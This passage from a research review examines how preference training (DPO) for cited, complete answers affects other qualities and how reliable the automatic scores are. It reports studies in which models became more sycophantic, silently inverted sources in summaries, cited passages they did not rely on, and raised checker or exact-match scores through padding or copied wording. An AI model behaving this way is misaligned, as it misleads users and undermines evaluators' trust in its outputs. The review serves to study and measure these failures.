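| Alternating by shortfall | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The three joint methods clearly beat staged training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, every method scored between 72% and 76%, and none was consistently best. The weighted sum took up to 58% longer than staged training, while alternating took only slightly longer.

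Alternating between two DPO criteria would be just as easy, and would mean mixing some completeness pairs into the citation round. Sim and colleagues similarly kept rewarding correct answers and citations in the second stage of their reinforcement learning.

### How general preference training changes other qualities

So far, the model has trained on every criterion at some point. Developers also need to know what happens to qualities that never appear in the labels. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models on general preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then applied either DPO or reinforcement learning with PPO. These are the average changes over the whole process:

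| Quality | Test | Change | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Agreeing with biased statements | Up 150% | Fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer in TruthfulQA | Accuracy down 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked it to keep private | Leaks up 12% | DPO or PPO |
| Ethics | Recognising immoral actions | Errors down from 57% to about 39% | Both stages |
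| Toxicity | Continuing provocative sentences | Little change | None |

Fine-tuning, rather than DPO, caused most of the changes in stereotyping and truthfulness. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly more toxic, because some of the chosen answers they learned to imitate were toxic. DPO then made them slightly less toxic, because the rejected answers were toxic more often than the chosen ones (8.6% scored as highly toxic, compared with 5.7%).

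The results for stereotyping and ethics are harder to interpret because a model that simply learned to say "yes" more often would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. In the stereotyping test, the model has to say whether it agrees with a biased statement, so "yes" is always the bad answer. In the ethics test, it has to say whether an immoral action is against human morality, so "yes" is always the right answer. Li and colleagues suggest that a tendency to agree with users explains the rise in stereotyping, but they don't extend the idea to ethics, where it could explain much of the improvement. Adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would settle whether it does.

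Newer results on privacy also depend on how the request is worded. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested successive versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model. After DPO, the model leaked confidential records much less often when asked for them directly, but it became more willing to strip the author and licence from copied work. The 70B version, whose last stage was DPO, had learned to refuse obvious requests but not to protect the information. It leaked in 4% of direct requests, but in 95% of requests that gave a wrong value and asked the model to correct it.

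Other tests also found a mix of gains and losses. In *Dual Optimal* (2026), a Tulu-2 model scored higher on trustworthiness and empathy after DPO, but lower on creativity and on resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Side effects also occur outside preference training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased stereotyping and, to a lesser extent, toxicity.

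### When preference training makes summaries less faithful

The result closest to cited answers is in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. The documents in each pair are identical except that one makes a claim the model agrees with and the other makes a conflicting claim. The model must summarise each document, so it should report the claim either way, though it may add a separate disclaimer.

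They measured the share of faithful summaries for documents that agree with the model's beliefs minus the share for documents that conflict with them. If this gap is zero, the model's beliefs don't affect how it reports a source.

| Model | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

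A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced the gap for Tulu-3 8B to 23.2 points but barely changed it for the 70B model.

After DPO, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries of safety-related documents that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Silent inversions, in which the summary states the opposite of the source without warning, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The kind of error matters as much as the rate, because a reader could not notice an inversion without opening the source.

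Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn this from preference data that marks faithful summaries of harmful claims as rejected. That can't be the whole cause, because in a controlled run without safety data, fine-tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5. Training for truthfulness could also contribute. GPT-4o rated the preference pairs for Tülu 3 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). A model that learns to prefer true statements may also favour them in summaries, where it should report what the source claims.

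The documents were an extreme test, since half of them presented, as findings of a large study, claims that the model rejected. Most retrieved documents are less provocative, but a developer who runs general preference training after a round of citation training should still recheck whether the answers match their sources.

### Side effects from the choice of writers

DPO can also transfer a habit that no individual pair displays. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, this rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage, although the preference data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations.

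The cause appears to be who wrote the answers. In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When one model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and another model $R$ writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Training on this reward makes the student more like $C$ and less like $R$ in every respect, including those unrelated to quality. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

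Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels. The model gave way 35% of the time when trained on the original labels and 0.6% when trained on the swapped ones. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other methods that learn from contrasts had at least as large an effect as DPO, while imitating the chosen answers had less than half DPO's effect. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples hardly helped, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

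Whether DPO increases sycophancy seems to depend on the preference data. In the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came from many writers, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the answers with the two Qwen models and trained again, it more than doubled. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) also suggests that the data matters. A bias towards harmless options appeared at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, which trained on comparisons of chat answers, but didn't appear in OLMo 3 32B Think, which trained on comparisons between stronger and weaker reasoning.

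PA-RAG's completeness and robustness pairs also contrast GPT-3.5's writing with Llama's. A generator trained on these pairs could pick up any habit more common in GPT-3.5, even one unrelated to completeness, but the citation pairs avoid this problem.

### Skill, labels or length

A model can improve on a criterion it wasn't trained on because of a shared skill, correlated labels, or a surface feature such as length. Gains from a shared skill should hold on new questions no matter who scores the answers, while gains from the other two could disappear when the judge or the data changes.

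Completeness and citation quality probably both depend on reading the documents carefully. Misreading caused most of the citation errors that Huang, Hu and colleagues examined, and it would also make a model miss correct answers. There is also some evidence that different behaviours share mechanisms inside models. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), two models were first trained with DPO against sycophancy. Removing an internal direction associated with sycophancy then also reduced a measure of lying, by 18% in Mistral-7B and 54% in Gemma-2-2B.

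Labels for different criteria can be correlated because one judge supplies them all. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score every answer on all four criteria. Each criterion had its own detailed scale, but a judge with a good overall impression of an answer may still score it highly on everything. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as a correlation between a judge's scores beyond what real ability explains.

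In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four judge models score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most of these criteria were above 0.93. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in correctness, completeness and style. Safety and conciseness were largely separate from that factor.

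To see what such a correlation could do, suppose the score differences on two criteria follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.93. The two criteria then prefer the same answer in

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(0.93)}{\pi} \approx 88\%$$

of pairs. A model that learned the first criterion perfectly would score 88% on the second without learning anything specific to it. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following brought honesty accuracy to 84.3%.

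The labels there really do seem to be interchangeable:

| Training | Accuracy on instruction following | Accuracy on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| Honesty only | 85.8% | 82.4% |

On each criterion, the model did slightly better after training on the other criterion's labels than after training on its own. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the model shows no sign of having learned anything distinct from either set of labels. If honesty involved even a partly separate skill, honesty training should have given the model some advantage on the honesty pairs. Bhandari and colleagues also found no pairs with opposite labels for the two criteria, so the model would not have needed to tell the criteria apart to fit the data.

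Scores on different criteria could also be correlated without a halo effect. Cui and colleagues collected answers from 17 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The stronger models probably followed instructions better and made fewer false claims, so even a perfect judge would give correlated scores. In that case, the trained model may have learned general answer quality, which is useful but isn't evidence that training for instruction following makes a model honest.

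Length and formatting could produce the same pattern if the judge favours long or neatly formatted answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO picked up biases that annotators share in every setting and model it tested. One dataset had planted biases, and the other had real preferences for length and formatting.

PA-RAG's robustness round also improved citation precision. This is weak evidence that robustness and citation draw on a shared skill, because the chosen answers in that round were also better cited than the rejected ones and had a different writer, and either difference could explain the gain.

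### Pairs that would separate the explanations

Researchers can vary one feature of a cited answer at a time. For example, the good answer about American independence gives both dates with correct citations. Replacing the 1783 date with an equally long, correctly cited sentence about the Declaration of Independence produces a second answer that differs from the first only in completeness, not in length or citation quality. If training on many such pairs also improves citations in new answers, the likely reason is that completeness and citation rely on a shared skill.

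Other sets of pairs, with the same prompts and the same number of examples, would test the other explanations. The table shows whether each explanation predicts better citations:

| Difference between chosen and rejected answers | Shared skill | Labels that move together | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen is more complete | Yes | No | No |
| Chosen is more complete and better cited | Yes | Yes | No |
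| Chosen is longer, but no more complete or better cited | No | No | Yes |
| None, with labels assigned at random | No | No | No |

The last row shows how much DPO changes the model when the labels contain no information. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used DPO on neutral pairs as a similar control. The same model should write both answers in every pair, to avoid the effect that Blank and colleagues found. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels, as they did, would be a further check, because an effect caused by the contrast between the answers should reverse.

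The final scores need the same care as the training labels. As in the experiment proposed for conflicting pairs, a separate citation checker should score new answers. For criteria that need a judge model, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends asking about one criterion at a time to limit halo effects. That may not be enough, because Feuer and colleagues found that asking separately changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of models. Also using judges from different model families would be safer. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a second judge from the same family adds little independent evidence.

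Finally, the comparison should account for the length of the new answers. *BA-DPO* does this for formatting by reweighting the trained model's answers so that their lengths match those of the reference model's answers. The same adjustment would show whether citations improved among answers of similar length, or whether the model just wrote shorter answers with fewer claims to support.

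## Whether the measures track the criteria

Most of the gains described so far are in automatic scores, such as a string match, a citation checker's verdict, the margin on a fixed set of pairs, or a judge model's preference. Training can raise any of these scores without improving the answers, and some are much easier to raise this way than others.

### Exact match and longer answers

PA-RAG's exact match checks whether each expected short answer appears anywhere in the response, so extra words can raise the score but never lower it. *ASQA* (2022), which introduced the dataset of ambiguous questions, warns that this measures only recall. A response that said every actress in *Dr. Quinn* played Ingrid would score 100%. A response that mentioned the right answer only to reject it would also score 100%. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which a string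 match accepts when the answer is Edward Hopper.

Wu and colleagues print several of Llama-2-13B's answers from before and after DPO. The later answer about Ingrid improved by naming both actresses, but it ended with a sentence about who played a different character. Exact match doesn't penalise that padding. Asked to name the process by which egg and sperm fuse, the model wrote about 100 words both times, and only the later answer contained the expected word, "fertilization". The earlier answer also claimed that the sperm's mitochondria enter the egg, which contradicts the document it cited. It would have scored 100% despite this error if it had included the expected word. Wu and colleagues don't report average answer lengths, so it is unclear how much of the gain in exact match came from longer answers.

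Exact match also rejects correct answers that use different words. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) had people check its exact-match results and found a false-positive rate of 3.5% and a false-negative rate of 11.2%. *LongRecall* (2025) tested a string-based measure on 300 difficult cases from QAMPARI, and the measure detected only 31% of the facts present.

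These misses could inflate a gain as well as hide one. In PA-RAG, GPT-3.5 had the expected strings in its prompt, so every chosen answer contains them word for word. The rejected answers are those that lack at least one string, and some may be correct paraphrases. DPO on these pairs could therefore teach the generator to use the dataset's wording, which would raise exact match without making the answers more complete.

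Some papers use the same name for a stricter test, in which the whole answer must equal the expected string. Length has the opposite effect on this test. In one experiment in *SanSi* (2026), training doubled the length of the answers and strict exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6, while the share that a grader marked correct barely changed (from 37.0% to 37.5%). Word-overlap scores are also sensitive to length. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) raised one model's score from 18.7 to 52.9 just by changing the prompt to get shorter answers.

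### How often citation checkers are wrong

The citation scores in PA-RAG have a more specific problem, because TRUE both repaired the citations in the training data and graded the final models. If TRUE wrongly accepts some kind of citation, the repair program leaves it in the chosen answers, the generator learns to produce more of it, and TRUE accepts it again in the test. Wu and colleagues defend TRUE by citing evaluations in which its judgments matched those of people, but a checker can match people on ordinary answers and still misjudge the answers of a model trained on its judgments.

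Checkers newer than TRUE still make many mistakes. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them on 11 datasets of claims and source documents. The best two scored 77.4% and 76.2% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The best two also often disagreed about which claims were unsupported. On five of 14 test sets (one dataset counts as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of the two were flagged by both.

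The errors also depended on wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording closely matched the document, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A generator could therefore raise its citation score by copying more of the document's wording.

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of supported statements and 25% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. If 70% of a model's statements are supported, the checker accepts 0.80 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 63.5% of them all. Now suppose training moves the model's wording closer to the documents without improving support, and the checker starts to accept half of the unsupported statements. The total accepted rises to 71%. This false gain of 7.5 points is about twice the 3.5 points that DPO added on average to citation recall in PA-RAG. It is far too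 small to explain the 46 points from fine-tuning, which must be mostly real. PA-RAG's citation round can't directly teach copying, because its pairs differ only in the citation, but the two earlier rounds could.

Checker errors affect rankings less. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of comparisons between systems and the best small checker misjudged 20%, but all of these mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant. Neither checker ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

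Even a perfect test of whether a source supports a statement would miss part of what people mean by a good citation. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated citations from 1 to 5 after reading all the retrieved passages. Scores from an entailment model of TRUE's type and size correlated at 0.41 with the ratings of single statements. For whole responses, the correlation was only 0.22 for citation recall and 0.17 for precision. One reason is that annotators care about the quality of the source. A film script and a physics textbook may both support a statement about inertia, but the textbook is the better citation. Another is that some sentences, such as a restatement of the question, need no citation. The correlations may be low partly because 62% of the ratings were the maximum, which leaves little variation to predict.

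Language models now do this job better than the older entailment models. Xu and colleagues' method, which uses GPT-4o and considers all the retrieved passages, reached 0.73 for statements and 0.67 for responses. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Qwen3-80B gave the same citation score as a human annotator for 81% of 200 statements. But specialised checkers aren't necessarily better. *MedCite* (2025) found that entailment models built for medicine agreed poorly with doctors, while general language models agreed much better.

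### Correct citations to sources the model didn't use

A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then look for a matching passage. They call this post-rationalisation, and the result can look exactly like a faithful citation.

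Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, improved a test that Wallat and colleagues had devised. It works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers a question from five passages, with one citation per sentence.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the citation for that sentence has moved to the altered passage.

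In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. The citation moved for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, all of which use Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, it moved for 2.9%.

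In another version of the test, the program added words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer then cited that passage between 79% and 90% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan also measured the rate without the added words, and it was 100%, so the added words did not raise it. Wallat and colleagues had no such control for their often-quoted figure that models post-rationalised up to 57% of citations.

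Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model through reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. None was significantly better than the original model, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

A moved citation shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the original answer from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also admit that the altered passage contains some of the sentence's words, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instructions.

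PA-RAG's citation round may even encourage post-rationalisation. Its prompts include the response up to the faulty citation, which trains the model to find a document that fits an existing sentence. This is good enough for a reader who only wants to verify the claim. It is more of a problem when the documents change, because a generator that answers from memory may keep giving the old answer and cite whichever new document looks closest.

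### A larger margin with worse answers

DPO margins are a less direct measure of quality than any of these scores, because they don't involve new answers. As explained earlier, the loss can fall even while both answers in a pair become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves.

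Suppose a citation round uses only pairs in which the good answer about American independence is chosen and the miscited one is rejected. Here are two possible results:

| | Good (chosen) | Miscited (rejected) | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Result 1 | 0.636 | 0.064 | 0.300 |
| Result 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.890 |

In both results, the good answer is ten times as likely as the miscited one. With β = 1, the margin rises from 0 to about 3.2 and the predicted chance of the right choice is 96%, so DPO can't distinguish between the two results. But in the second, the good answer is half as likely as before, and the share of complete answers has fallen from 70% to 11%. Citation scores would still look excellent, since 99% of the answers are correctly cited.

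Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, but Razin and colleagues found cases where it went to answers that meant the opposite of what they wanted. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. In a more realistic experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

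According to their analysis, displacement is worst when the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. Removing the most similar pairs preserved refusals better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. PA-RAG's citation pairs differ only in the document numbers, so probability could move to a third document or to no citation. This probably wasn't a serious problem, since the citation scores went up, and the low learning rate would have limited it.

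Long training can make displacement extreme. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The gap between them grew from about 12 to 129, even though the chosen answers became far less likely.

Even when training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, the answers the model generates may hardly change. On HelpSteer2, Liu and Yan's method raised the chance of choosing the preferred answer from 0.566 with ordinary DPO to 0.640, but the judge model mentioned earlier rated the two models' new answers as tied in most comparisons. Implicit rewards can also be poor guides to preferences outside the training data. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests a wide range of preferences,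 the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tülu 3 model ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% for a strong separate reward model.

The same caution applies to RACO's front for summary quality and conciseness, COS-DPO's hypervolumes, and Bhandari and colleagues' measurements of forgetting, all of which also come from fixed answers.

### Reward models and judges

Scoring new answers solves that problem, but the scores can favour a method that has already used the scoring model. Zhou and colleagues used the same reward models for training and scoring in their long-form tests of MODPO. They also tried a baseline that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but left it out of the main comparison as an "unfair oracle" because the same models select and grade the answer. MODPO and reinforcement learning have a milder form of this advantage, since they were trained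 with those models.

The effect can be large. If a reward is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both have the same variance, picking the best of 16 answers by reward raises the reward by about 2.5 standard deviations of quality, but an independent grader would find that quality rose by only 1.25. This probably doesn't explain MODPO's lead over reinforcement learning, which queries the reward models on new answers throughout training and so has more opportunity to exploit their errors. But it does make the improvement over the starting model hard to interpret.

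An independent judge model may still favour long or polished answers. Wu and colleagues describe no control for length in their GPT-3.5 comparisons. If DPO made the answers longer, both exact match and the judge could have scored them higher for their length, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that the answers improved. People also tend to favour longer answers. In 57% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that Liu and Yan used, the answer rated more helpful is the longer one, though some of those answers are presumably longer because they are better.

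A common way to correct for answer length is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses it as the main measure for this reason. When the criterion is completeness, a full correction would remove part of the real gain, because an answer that gives two dates has to be longer than an answer that gives one.

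Judges are also noisy. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) had a judge score the same 50 outputs 20 times, and accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. The judge also marked between 11% and 65% of refusals to answer as correct, depending on the system. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the reward model that served as judge agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of comparisons. A lead of a few points from one run of one judge is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

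### Comparing whole fronts

Methods with adjustable weights produce a set of models, so comparing them means comparing their Pareto fronts. The comparison is clearest when one method dominates another, which means that the fronts differ and, for every model from the second method, the first has a model that scores at least as well on both criteria. Changing the units doesn't affect this result, as long as higher numbers still mean better performance.

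Fronts often cross, and researchers then compare them by hypervolume. With two criteria, each model on a front defines a rectangle, with one corner at the model's scores and the opposite corner at a fixed poor result called the reference point. The front's hypervolume is the total area its rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Suppose method A produces two specialists, with rewards for completeness and citations of (4, 1) and (1, 4), and method B produces a single balanced model at (2.5, 2.5). Neither front dominates the other. With the starting model, at (0, 0), as the reference point, A's two rectangles each have an area of 4 and overlap by 1, so together they cover 7, while B's covers 6.25.

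| Scale | Reference point | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (0, 0) | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| Reward | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Win rate against the starting model | (50%, 50%) | 0.169 | 0.180 |

Moving the reference point up by half a unit makes B win, because it removes most of the area that A gets from each specialist's weaker criterion. Keeping the reference point at the starting model but converting rewards to Bradley-Terry win rates also makes B win. A reward of 4 corresponds to a win rate of 98% and a reward of 2.5 to 92%, so the specialists gain little from their higher rewards. Doubling one reward and its reference value would double both areas and leave the ranking unchanged.

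A paper that reports hypervolume should state the reference point and publish the individual scores, so that readers can recompute it with other reference points. Small differences, such as MAESTRO's narrow lead on summaries, mean little without this information.

Showing only the results on a front also favours lucky scores. Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on a front. When scores are noisy, some of those results are there partly by luck, and a method with more checkpoints has more chances to get a lucky score. Choosing the checkpoints on one set of questions and scoring them on another would avoid this bias.

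### A fair test of the rival methods

A fair test would start every method from the same fine-tuned generator, with the same preference pairs and tuning budget. It should include staged training, pooled pairs, the weighted loss, MODPO and RACO. Each model would then write new answers to questions from datasets inside and outside the training data. The researchers should also record the log probabilities of chosen and rejected answers to detect displacement, but they shouldn't use them to pick a winner.

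For completeness, graders would mark which of the expected answers each response gives, in any wording, and count its wrong answers. For citations, a checker that wasn't used to build the training pairs could make the first pass. People who don't know which method wrote which answer would then grade a few hundred statements from each method. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends a similar division, with automatic checkers for triage and people for high-stakes judgements.

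The human grades can also correct the checker. If it accepts a share $a$ of supported statements and a share $b$ of unsupported ones, and reports that a share $m$ of all statements have support, the true share is

$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

In the earlier example, where copying raised the reported figure to 71%, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.5, so the formula gives the true 70%. With the old value of $b$, 0.25, it would give 84%. The researchers therefore need to estimate the error rates separately for each method. Godbole and Jia found that this kind of correction can reduce the bias, but not always. Khan and Bhuyan's test, with its control, would show whether any method makes the model more likely to cite passages because of a few matching words.

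All the models should have the same limit on answer length, and the results should include a comparison of answers of similar length alongside the overall averages. Readers can then see whether a method wins only when its answers are longer, and decide whether the extra text is worth having.

Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points, about the size of the gap that Wu and colleagues found when they swapped the completeness and robustness rounds. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.63 points. That would be enough to confirm the largest of their gaps (1.6 points), but confirming the smallest (0.9 points) would take about ten runs per method.
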